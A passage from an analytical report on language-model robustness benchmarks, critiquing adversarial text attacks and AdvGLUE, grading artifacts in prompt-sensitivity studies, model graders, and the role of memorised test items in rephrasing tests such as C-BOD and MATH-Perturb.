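One can estimate from this how many labels changed. If the attacks reversed the sentiment of some texts and left the rest as easy to read as before, they must have reversed about 22% of all the texts. Removing these invalid cases would then lower an attack success rate of 90% to about 70%. If the attacks instead garbled some texts so badly that people could only guess the sentiment, they must have garbled about 44%. The attacks probably did both, since participants rated the clarity of altered texts at 2.6 on average on a four-point scale, compared with 3.4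 for unaltered ones.

For texts altered by BAE and CLARE, people chose the original label only 55.4% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Both attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding text, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. For texts altered by TextFooler, people chose the original label 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 88.8% for unaltered texts. A high success rate for BAE is therefore much weaker evidence of a fragile model than a high success rate for TextFooler.

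*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* reports less favorable results for TextFooler. People rated whether the changes preserved the text's meaning on a five-point scale, where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree". TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, and those of an older attack that used a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70.

But a loss of meaning doesn't always change the label. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues also gave TextFooler a low rating for preserving meaning (2.47 out of 4), even though they usually chose the original label. Sentiment is probably an easy case, though. If the task is to decide whether two questions have the same meaning, a small change in meaning is more likely to change the correct answer.

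*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* also tested what happens when an attack has to follow stricter rules. The researchers used human ratings to choose new thresholds for TextFooler: a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new word, and at least 0.98 between the old and new sentence. They also rejected any change that introduced an error according to a grammar checker. They then attacked BERT with both versions:

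| Dataset | Success rate, original rules | Success rate, stricter rules | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
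| The same task, more varied texts (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

So BERT looks very fragile under one set of rules and fairly robust under the other. Most of the difference came from the rule on word similarity. Removing that rule raised the attack's success rate on short film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it to only 11.6%.

Strict thresholds also exclude many substitutions that don't change the correct label. The participants recruited by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave TextFooler's altered reviews the original label almost as often as they did unaltered ones, so many of the excluded successes on reviews were probably real errors by BERT. The stricter success rate is better read as a conservative estimate of BERT's fragility than as the true figure.

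### How AdvGLUE was built

Wang and colleagues used five GLUE tasks. In SST-2, the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative, and in QQP, whether two questions mean the same thing. In MNLI and RTE, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

Adversarial GLUE combines 14 methods of making GLUE tasks harder. Five change individual words, using typos, synonyms or both. Another five rephrase sentences or add distractions, such as a random web address or the phrase "and true is true". The other four use difficult examples that people wrote by hand or produced from templates.

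Wang and colleagues ran the automatic attacks on words and sentence structure against BERT, its 2019 successor RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They then filtered the successful attacks in three steps:

1. They kept an altered text only if it fooled all three models.
2. They discarded texts in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks, they kept the texts that an automatic score rated as most similar to the originals.
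3. They showed each remaining text to five crowd workers, who had first passed a training round. A text stayed in if at least four of them agreed on a label and it was the original one.

Wang and colleagues report that around 90% of the generated examples changed the original meaning or misled the annotators as well. Their own breakdown of the filtering doesn't support this. For the word-level attacks, averaging their figures over the five tasks gives:

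| What happened to the altered text | Share |
|---|---|
| It did not fool all three models | 54.6% |
| It had too many changed words | 25.9% |
| The annotators did not agree on a label | 7.7% |
| The annotators agreed on a different label | 4.6% |
| It entered the benchmark | 7.2% |

Annotators never saw about 80% of the texts. Most of these were removed because they did not fool every model, but that filter does not test whether a text's meaning has changed. For example, a typo that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can still be valid.

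The annotators rejected most of the texts they saw, 40% because they didn't agree enough on a label and 23% because they agreed on a different one. Some of these rejections would have happened without an attack, since the majority vote of the same pool of workers differed from the official label on 5% to 15% of unaltered items, depending on the task. The plausible edits in Brittlebench almost always passed human checks, but no algorithm had searched for edits that hurt a model's performance.

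The first filter may have increased the share of changed labels, because requiring an attack to work on several models selects for changed labels as well as for shared weaknesses. If a substitution turns a positive review into a negative one, every competent model will classify it as negative, and the text will count as fooling all three. On SST-2, the annotators agreed on a different label for 21% of the TextFooler texts they saw, compared with 4% for the typo attack TextBugger. The 21% seems high given how well TextFooler did with the participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, but the two studies used different texts and annotators, so this comparison is only suggestive.

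Limiting changes to 15% of the words probably did little to keep the original labels correct, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a short review. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between how much text an attack changed and whether people chose the original label.

The human check was not perfect either. In one QQP item that passed it, the original question asked which people you have never met "have influenced your life the most". The attack changed "influenced" to "infected". The answer key still treats the altered question as meaning the same as one about who has had the greatest influence on your life, though a model that answers "not the same" is arguably right.

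Of AdvGLUE's 4,978 test items, 1,760 (35%) did not go through the human check described above, although its website states that annotators highly agreed on every example in the dataset. Wang and colleagues considered the distractions added to 1,013 of these items valid by definition, and relied on the original creators' work for the other 747, which were written by humans. This is reasonable for most of the unchecked items, since adding a web address to a film review, for example, doesn't change whether the review is positive.

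### A test made from other models' errors

All the models that Wang and colleagues tested did far worse on AdvGLUE than on ordinary GLUE items:

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8% | 33.7% | 52.1 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2% | 41.7% | 51.5 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4% | 50.2% | 41.2 |
| T5 | 90.4% | 56.8% | 33.6 |
| ALBERT | 91.9% | 59.2% | 32.7 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7% | 60.9% | 31.8 |

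ELECTRA had the highest score on GLUE and the second lowest on AdvGLUE. Differences in clean accuracy clearly can't explain the ranking on AdvGLUE.

Some of these scores are lower than guessing would produce. BERT got 33% on SST-2, where guessing would get 50%. In the QQP test set, the correct answer is "not the same" for 70% of the items, so a program that always gave that answer would have beaten all ten models that Wang and colleagues tested. The ten include four versions of BERT and RoBERTa that were specially trained to be more robust.

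Scores are this low because Wang and colleagues selected attacked texts that BERT and RoBERTa had gotten wrong. The versions of BERT and RoBERTa in the table would have scored near zero on these texts if Wang and colleagues had not retrained them with different random seeds.

Selecting items this way can make one of two equally robust models look much more robust than the other. Suppose models A and B each fail on 100 of 1,000 altered items, and their failures are independent. A would score 0% and B about 90% on a test built from the 100 items A got wrong. A test built from B's errors would reverse the ranking.

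Wang and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that their filtering picked out weaknesses that different models share. They point to ELECTRA, which did worse than RoBERTa even though the attacks had targeted RoBERTa and not ELECTRA. This is good evidence that the items capture more than weaknesses specific to BERT and RoBERTa. But ELECTRA is from the same generation and was trained on the same GLUE data, so it may share weaknesses with them that later models lack. Later models may also have weaknesses of their own, which a fixed set of items from 2021 can't reveal. A high score on AdvGLUE therefore doesn't show that a model would withstand a new attack aimed at it.

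### Choosing the right clean baseline

The differences in the table above also depend on the baseline. Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on AdvGLUE with accuracy on the whole GLUE development set, but the items in AdvGLUE are not a random sample of that set. The right baseline is accuracy on the unaltered versions of the same items.

Suppose a model scores 92% on all of GLUE, 85% on the original versions of the items in the adversarial set, and 70% on the altered versions. The alterations lowered its score by 15 points, and the other 7 points of the apparent 22-point drop arise because the chosen items were harder than average. If the chosen items were easier than average, the same comparison would understate the effect of the alterations. Either could happen, because an attack is most likely to succeed on items the model only just got right, which tend to be hard, while the annotators'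 removal of ambiguous items leaves easier ones.

The 747 human-written items, such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying", are not alterations of GLUE examples, so they have no clean versions. They test whether a model can handle difficult language rather than whether a change of wording makes its answers worse. Models scored especially low on them. DeBERTa got only 22.8% of one group right, compared with 63% to 75% on the word-level attacks. Part of the drop from GLUE to AdvGLUE therefore comes from harder questions.

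*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used the corresponding clean GLUE items as its baseline. With the prompt that gave each model its best score on altered items, GPT-4's score fell from 88.3% on the clean items to 78.4% on the altered ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 79.1% to 67.4%. Both drops are far smaller than those in the 2021 table.

*DecodingTrust* describes GPT-4 as more robust than GPT-3.5 because it was more accurate on the altered items. GPT-4 led by 11.0 points on those items, but it also led by 9.2 points on the clean ones. Most of its lead therefore reflects ordinary accuracy, and only about 2 points could come from better resistance to the alterations.

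The evaluation also compares the two models with the best entry on AdvGLUE's leaderboard at the time, whose accuracy fell from 92.7% on clean items to 65.8% on altered ones. GPT-4 was less accurate than this model on clean items but more accurate on altered ones, so clean accuracy can't explain its advantage on the altered items. The way the test items were selected might explain some of it, because they were items that BERT-like models got wrong, and the leaderboard model may have been more similar to those models than GPT-4 was. *DecodingTrust* describes matched clean items only for the GPT models, so the leaderboard model's drop of 26.9 points may not be directly comparable with theirs.

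Some of the errors came from replies outside the permitted answers. With one prompt, GPT-3.5 gave such replies to 2.6% of clean items and 9.8% of altered ones. It often replied that the sentence was jumbled or unclear, which may have been the most sensible reply to some of these texts.

### AdvGLUE++ and recent uses

*DecodingTrust* also introduced AdvGLUE++, which adds attacks designed for more recent models such as Alpaca, an early open chat model. Its items are less dated, but they are still fixed, and newer models may fail on different ones.

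The original AdvGLUE is also still in use. The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) includes all five AdvGLUE tasks in its aiXamine evaluation service and presents the results as a guide to how a model might behave when adversaries target it after deployment. The results are weak evidence of this, because most of AdvGLUE's items come from attacks on BERT and RoBERTa, whereas a real adversary can search for inputs that fool the deployed model.

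More recently, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) used AdvGLUE++ in *Decomposed Trust*, a study of how compressing language models to save memory and computing power affects them. They compressed Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 models by replacing large weight matrices with products of smaller ones, then measured the absolute drop in accuracy between GLUE and AdvGLUE++ on SST-2, QQP and MNLI. The compressed models mostly had smaller drops, and the researchers conclude that compression generally makes models more robust.

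But the compressed models may just have had fewer correct answers to lose. Their performance on a test of moral judgment fell by up to 40% when the prompt contained no worked examples, which is some reason to suspect this.

Other results in the study fit the same explanation. Drops were generally larger for Llama 2 models with 13 billion parameters than for those with 7 billion, and for chat versions than for base versions. Models with extra training in mathematics or programming often had larger drops too, and Asante and colleagues report that such training improves accuracy on clean input. The models that lost more points may really be more fragile, as Asante and colleagues believe, but they are also the ones one would expect to be more capable, so differences in clean accuracy could produce the same pattern.

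## Rescoring prompt-sensitivity tests: drops caused by the grading method

When an attack changes the correct answer to a question but the answer key stays the same, as in some AdvGLUE items, a model can lose points for a correct answer. It can also lose points when the key is correct but the grading program doesn't recognise the answer. If a new wording makes the program miss more correct answers, accuracy appears to fall even though the answers are as good as before.

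Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the grading method explains much of language models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording. They put the same test questions into 12 prompt templates and graded seven models' answers in two ways. Scores often varied widely between templates under the usual automatic methods, which they call heuristics, but most of that variation disappeared when a language model did the grading.

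### How a change of format becomes an error

In many multiple-choice tests, researchers calculate the probability the model gives to each option as a continuation of the prompt, for example to the letters A, B, C and D, and count the most probable one as its answer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) recommends this method, known as likelihood scoring, partly because the model writes no reply that a program could misread.

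However, the result can depend on whether the prompt leads the model to begin its answer with a letter. One of the 12 templates asks for the sentence "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts with "I", so all four letters are unlikely as the first word, and the small differences in their probabilities may have little to do with the question. If B were always slightly more likely than the other letters, the model would score about 25% on questions it could answer correctly.

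When the model writes a reply, a program has to find the answer in it. A typical rule searches for "Final answer:" and takes what follows. If the reply ends with "so it must be B", the program finds nothing and usually marks the reply wrong. The program can also find an answer but fail to match it with the answer key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test on which the same replies scored 0.3% under a rule requiring an exact match and 80.0% under one that checked only the beginning of each reply.

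Hua and colleagues graded answers to questions about stories by F1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. It combines the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. If the reference is "50 years", the replies "Fifty years" and "He was away for 50 years" both score only 0.5, the first because "Fifty" doesn't match "50" and the second because four of its six words are extra. A template that encourages full sentences can therefore lower the score without making any answer worse.

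A model grader receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply's answer matches the reference. Hua and colleagues mostly used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and instructed it to ignore explanations and judge only the final answer. A model grader can accept "Fifty years" for "50 years", but it can also make mistakes.

### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with an original prompt and again with an altered one. A program counts replies it can't parse as wrong, and accuracy falls from 90% to 78%. Someone then reads the unparsed replies by hand:

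| | Original prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Parsed, correct | 90 | 78 |
| Parsed, wrong | 8 | 8 |
| Unparsed, correct when read by hand | 2 | 12 |
| Unparsed, wrong when read by hand | 0 | 2 |
| All correct answers | 92 | 90 |

The model really lost 2 points, and the other 10 came from the grading.

The number of unparsed replies limits how large the drop can be, even before anyone reads them. Clean accuracy must be between 90% and 92%, and perturbed accuracy between 78% and 92%, so the true change is between a gain of 2 points and a loss of 14. Reading the 16 unparsed replies determines the exact change, provided the program graded the other 184 correctly.

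Leaving out the unparsed replies gives 90 out of 98 (91.8%) and 78 out of 86 (90.7%), a drop of about one point. This is close to the true drop only because most of the unparsed replies were right. If all 14 unparsed replies to the altered prompt had been nonsense, the model would have lost 14 points, and the calculation would still show a drop of about one.

### What changed under the model grader

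Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond were multiple-choice. The other three were NarrativeQA (questions about novels and film scripts), MATH, and SimpleQA (short factual questions). For the multiple-choice questions, eight templates labeled the options with letters and four with numbers.

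Google's Gemma-2 produced the most striking result. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the model grader, its accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Since 25% is chance level and 90% is about the average under the model grader, likelihood scoring seems to have worked for some templates and failed completely for others.

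Hua and colleagues also give the range under the model grader as 0.17, or 17 points. This must be a mistake, because the range of 12 scores can't be more than about five times their standard deviation, which limits it to about 2.5 points here. They may have meant 0.017.

Two older models showed the same pattern, so the stability under a model grader is not limited to newer models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, switching to a model grader reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56%.

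Templates can also change which model looks best. To measure this, Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and averaged the rank correlation over all pairs of templates. A correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order under both templates, and −1 means they rank in the opposite order.

| Benchmark | Heuristic grading | Model grader, same models | Model grader, all seven models |
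|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

(For NarrativeQA, the text of the paper says that the correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.87, while its table has 0.59 as the starting point.)

The last column overstates how stable the rankings are among models of similar ability, because it adds three commercial models. On ARC-Challenge, these were all well ahead of the open models and so rarely changed places with them. Among the four open models, the GPQA correlation was only 0.50. With four models, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so 0.50 corresponds to roughly two swaps between templates.

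On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the two methods also graded different things. Likelihood scoring used the tested model's probabilities, while the model grader used the tested model's written replies. The results show that the replies were more stable than the probabilities, which is good for people who read the replies, but they don't show that a program misread any answers.

The study compares two ways of grading written replies only on NarrativeQA and MATH. On MATH, the method made almost no difference because the grading program could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions. The NarrativeQA result is therefore the study's only direct evidence that changing how replies are scored makes rankings more stable.

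Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, graded the same replies in different ways on a much larger scale, with 36 open models and 15 tasks. They told the models to end with "Final answer:" and compared a pattern-matching program with labels from a language model, which agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. The program often gave much lower scores:

| Model and type of task | Points lost | Due to unparsed replies | Due to failed matches |
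|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3 8B, mathematics | 5.4 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B, questions about a passage | 30.8 | 0.0 | 30.8 |

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues didn't vary the prompt, so rewording didn't cause these drops. But their results show that grading errors can be larger than most of the drops that robustness studies report, and that these errors differ greatly between models. Counting unparsed replies would miss most of the error in the last two rows, where the program found an answer in almost every reply but the scores were still 24 and 31 points too low.

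### Individual answers still change

Hua and colleagues had three students grade the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model per benchmark. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

But on the other 27% of questions, at least one template changed whether the model was right, and on GPQA the share was 48%. Grading errors are unlikely to explain much of this, since people read every reply and mostly agreed with each other.

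On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's correctness changed between templates on 14% of the questions the students graded, but changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right mostly cancelled out, so its average accuracy barely moved. If it averaged 90% on those questions, as it did on the full benchmark, its worst-case accuracy (the share of questions it got right with all 12 templates) was between 77% and 86%. The argument that prompt sensitivity comes from grading is therefore much stronger for average accuracy than for individual answers.

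### Errors made by the model grader

Suppose a grader rejects a share *r* of correct answers and accepts a share *w* of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is *a*, the scored accuracy is:

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

If *r* rises when the prompt changes, the score falls even if *a* stays the same. If *r* and *w* stay the same, the drop in the score is the true drop multiplied by (1 − r − w), so a lenient or careless grader makes models look more robust than they are.

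Grading errors matter most for free-text answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that Qwen-3 14B, used as a grader, was right 99% of the time on ARC-Challenge but only 81% on CoQA, where the answers are short phrases about a passage. If it misjudged 19% of correct answers and 19% of wrong ones, a true accuracy drop of 10 points would be measured as 6.2 points.

Such errors are too small to explain the main result of *Flaw or Artifact?*, in which Gemma-2's standard deviation fell from 28 points to 0.5. The grader also agreed closely with the students. Its kappa was 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was weakest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the students agreed with each other only slightly more there.

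A model grader can also add variation. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and 2.0 points when Gemini graded them itself. The answers should have been the same in both cases, so the extra variation probably came from the grader.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) replied directly to Hua and colleagues in *JudgeSense*, which tested how sensitive model graders are to the wording of their instructions. They gave 25 graders the same items under two equivalent instructions, and also repeated each instruction unchanged to measure how often a grader disagreed with itself when the wording stayed the same. Rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points more than repetition did when graders judged whether a statement was factually correct, and by 18.1 points more when they rated the coherence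 of a summary from 1 to 5.

Even when a model only has to check an answer against a reference, its grades can depend on how the instruction is worded. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models score answers against a reference from 1 to 5, using five wordings of the instruction. Agreement between the wordings averaged a kappa of 0.47 and ranged from 0.20 for one grader to 0.85 for another. Hua and colleagues asked their grader for a yes-or-no decision, which leaves less room for disagreement than a five-point scale. They also used the same grading instruction for every template, so this instability shouldn't bias their comparison much, though another wording might have given different accuracies.

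### Altered templates and altered questions

Hua and colleagues varied the prompt templates but never altered the questions. A new template often asks for the answer in a new form, which can confuse a grading program, whereas a typo in a question usually leaves the form of the answer unchanged. Their explanation also can't apply to TextFooler's attack on BERT, because that kind of classifier always returns a permitted label. It fits PromptRobust better, since some of the models tested there gave replies that weren't valid labels.

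Later evidence is mixed. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three conditions: no added prompt, an expert persona, and a required format. None of the models scored significantly differently across the conditions, and GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4's scores each varied by no more than 2 points. However, the strongest models answered 97–99% of questions correctly, so they can have been close to choosing a different answer on only a few.

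However, *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. Romanou and colleagues still found drops on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 when they altered the questions.

### Reporting unparsed answers separately

Researchers disagree about what to do with replies that a program can't parse. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out, after a manual check found that they contained contradictory answers, endless repetition, or answers buried in thousands of words. That finding seems to favor counting them as wrong, because a model that gives two contradictory answers hasn't answered the question.

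Either policy is easier to interpret if the share of parsed replies appears next to the score, as in *TempoBench* (2025). When unparsed replies count as wrong, the two are related by:

scored accuracy = share of replies parsed × accuracy among parsed replies

In the 100-question example, this gives 98% × 91.8% = 90% for the original prompt and 86% × 90.7% = 78% for the altered one. Nearly all of the drop comes from the share of replies parsed, so the researcher knows to check the unparsed replies before concluding that the model got worse at the task. *Promptception* (2025) automates part of this step by having a language model try to identify the chosen option when the pattern-matching program can't find an answer in a reply. Bellibatlu and colleagues also record refusals separately from garbled output, since refusing to answer is a different problem from answering unclearly.

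Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues regard following a format as a real skill, but one that researchers should measure separately from knowledge or reasoning. For some users it matters just as much, because if a hospital's software expects a structured record, a correct diagnosis in the wrong format may never reach the database. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) tested small models on clinical notes and found that when a program could extract nothing from a reply, the model had usually repeated itself endlessly, which a more lenient grader couldn't have fixed. For a user whose software can't read the 14 unparsed replies in the example, accuracy did fall from 90% to 78%.

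## Rephrased benchmark questions: drops caused by memorised test items

A model can also do worse on altered questions because memorised answers inflated its score on the originals. Benchmark questions circulate online and can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out.

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 10% of a test's questions and can solve 70% of the rest. It scores 10% + (90% × 70%) = 73%. If rephrasing every question prevents recall, and the model can solve 70% of the memorised questions too, its score falls to 70%. The 3-point drop comes entirely from lost recall, although it looks the same as a drop caused by trouble with the new wording.

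If a model has memorised a share *m* of the questions and can solve a share *s* without recall, losing recall lowers its accuracy by *m*(1 − *s*). Recall only adds points on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. With 10% of the test memorised, the drop is therefore 5 points for a model that can solve half the questions without recall, but only 1 point for one that can solve 90%.

### How C-BOD rephrases questions

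*Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector (C-BOD), which tests whether models depend on the wording of well-known benchmarks. A language model rephrases each question but leaves the answer options unchanged. C-BOD compares the tested model's accuracy on the original and rephrased questions.

The main benchmark was MMLU, a 2020 set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced one rephrased version at a temperature of 0.5, and DeepSeek 3 produced another at 1.0. Cohen-Inger and colleagues use temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, as their measure of distortion. Claude's version was milder by that measure, but its questions were less similar to the originals (a mean cosine similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.88 for DeepSeek's),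 so it probably changed the wording more.

OpenAI's o3 model checked whether the rephrased questions kept their meaning, and people reviewed about a fifth of them. Some doubtful cases got through. "Which of the following is NOT a characteristic of bacteria?" became "Which of the listed options fails to represent a defining trait of bacterial organisms?" The new question is clumsier, and a characteristic needn't be a defining trait. One mathematics question originally divides 7 by the reciprocal of an integer, but its rephrased version divides 7 by the integer itself. No integer satisfies either condition as printed in the paper.

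### McNemar's test

C-BOD uses McNemar's test to decide whether a drop is larger than chance would explain. Take the four-outcome table from the start of this report, where a model loses 80 correct answers out of 1,000 and gains 50. McNemar's test ignores the 870 items on which correctness stayed the same. If the alteration were as likely to repair an answer as to break one, each of the other 130 would be like a coin toss. With *b* answers lost and *c* gained, the test statistic is:

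(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = 30² ÷ 130 = 900 ÷ 130 = 6.9

Chance alone would produce a value of 6.9 or more slightly less than 1% of the time, so the drop is statistically significant by the usual 5% standard.

The standard error shows how precisely the test measured the drop. For *n* items it is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n = √129.1 ÷ 1,000 = 1.1 percentage points

The drop is 3.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 5.2. If the researcher had ignored the pairing and treated the two runs as separate samples of questions, the standard error would have been 1.8 points and the drop would not have been significant. Pairing reduces the standard error because most questions are easy for the model in both versions or hard in both.

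*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends an exact, one-sided form of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probability directly and checks only for losses. That probability is about 0.5% for 80 or more losses among 130 changes. If a benchmark contains several versions of the same question, their results are not independent, and the ordinary standard error is usually too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that correct for this.

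### C-BOD's results by model size and accuracy

Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested 27 open models with up to 27 billion parameters, and five OpenAI models. With Claude's rephrasings, 22 of the open models and all five OpenAI models did significantly worse. The drops were small. They averaged 2.15% of clean accuracy for the open models. (The paper's abstract gives 2.75%, which is the average for only the 22 with significant drops.)

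| Model | Original | Rephrased by Claude | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.1% | 28.1% | 0.0 points | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.1% | 55.5% | 0.6 points | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% | 45.2% | 0.7 points | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.2% | 36.5% | 1.8 points | 4.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.0% | 64.3% | 2.7 points | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.9% | 65.9% | 1.0 points | 1.5% |
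| GPT-4.1-nano | 69.7% | 67.5% | 2.2 points | 3.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 88.4% | 2.2 points | 2.4% |

Cohen-Inger and colleagues report that larger and more accurate models tended to have larger relative drops, and take this as a sign that these models depend more on benchmark wording. The trend by size has many exceptions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had the largest relative drop, and within the Qwen3 family the drop rises up to 4 billion parameters and then falls. Among the OpenAI models, the two most accurate had the smallest relative drops. Some rows of the results are also inconsistent. For example, Gemma 12B is listed as slightly more accurate on the rephrased questions, but also as losing 320 correct answers.

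More accurate models showed larger drops partly because their scores started further above chance. Cohen-Inger and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.2 1B was stable because small models memorise less, but its accuracy on the original questions was only 3 points above chance.

If memorisation caused the whole drop, the formula above would put the share of questions memorised at about 7% for GPT-4.1-nano and 19% for GPT-5-mini, although both lost 2.2 points. GPT-5-mini may have memorised more, since larger models memorise more of their training data, but the drops alone don't show that it did.

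### Memorisation or sensitivity to wording?

C-BOD flags a model as overfitted whenever it does significantly worse on the rephrased questions. But a model that has memorised nothing may also do worse if the new wording is harder to understand. Newly written questions of the same difficulty and style can help separate the explanations, especially if researchers rephrase those too. These are the scores one would expect from three imaginary models:

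| | Original | Original, rephrased | New | New, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised questions, recalls them only in the original wording | 73% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Memorised questions, recalls them in any wording | 73% | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| Memorised nothing, but finds rephrased text harder | 73% | 70% | 73% | 70% |

C-BOD only has the first two columns, in which the first and third models look identical. It would also miss the second model completely.

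Cohen-Inger and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPQA, a newer set of difficult questions that they believe has had little influence on training. Gemma 2B's relative drop was 14.9% on GPQA, compared with 1.9% on MMLU, and Gemma 7B's was 10.6%, compared with 1.6%. If memorisation were the main cause, the drops should have been smaller on GPQA, so these results suggest that rephrasing can lower scores a lot without any memorisation. The comparison is rough, because a different model wrote the GPQA rephrasings and the test covered only six models and 546 questions.

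The direction of individual changes is another clue to whether a drop comes from memorisation, because loss of recall can only turn right answers into wrong ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports many cases of models failing the original question and then answering a paraphrase correctly, and concludes that apparent signs of contamination may partly be sensitivity to wording. C-BOD counts changes in both directions but reports only the difference between them, so readers can't tell how often wrong answers became right.

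Some evidence suggests that memorisation causes these drops. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for MMLU questions and found that rewording tended to lower accuracy most in the subjects whose questions were most exposed online. Memorisation would produce this pattern, though exact wording may also matter more in some of these subjects, such as law.

Xiao and Cheng (2026) had a better control in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They analysed results from an earlier project in which researchers deliberately trained copies of Llama 2 7B on test questions. The models answered original, paraphrased and newly generated questions from four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, even clean models without this training did about 21 points worse on the paraphrases.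 Paraphrasing had made the questions harder, so C-BOD's test would have flagged these clean models as overfitted.

Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted the clean model's drop from each trained model's drop. This excess drop averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the test questions, while the two models trained only on the benchmark's official training questions had none. The method did not detect models trained on the paraphrased test questions, because they did relatively well on the paraphrases. These models could be detected with the new questions, on which they scored 33.4 points lower than on the paraphrases.

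Xiao and Cheng found little sign that contamination had changed the rankings of 47 public models. Only three of 188 model-benchmark pairs were outliers on both the paraphrased and the new questions. But they compared each public model with the group median, which would not reveal contamination shared by most of the models.

### Changing the problem as well as the wording

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed what the questions ask. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and had graduate students write two versions of each, both with small edits. The simple edit, often a change of numbers, leaves the original method usable. The hard edit requires a different, harder method. Both edits change the correct answer, so a model can't succeed by recalling the old one, and neither is a perturbation in the sense used so far.

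Some of the problems came from MATH's training set, which developers may legitimately use for training, and others from its test set. Comparing the two gives a rough control for memorisation:

| Model | Training problems, original | Training problems, simple edit | Test problems, original | Test problems, simple edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 26.1% |
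| NuminaMath-7B | 51.2% | 44.5% | 33.0% | 33.9% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% |

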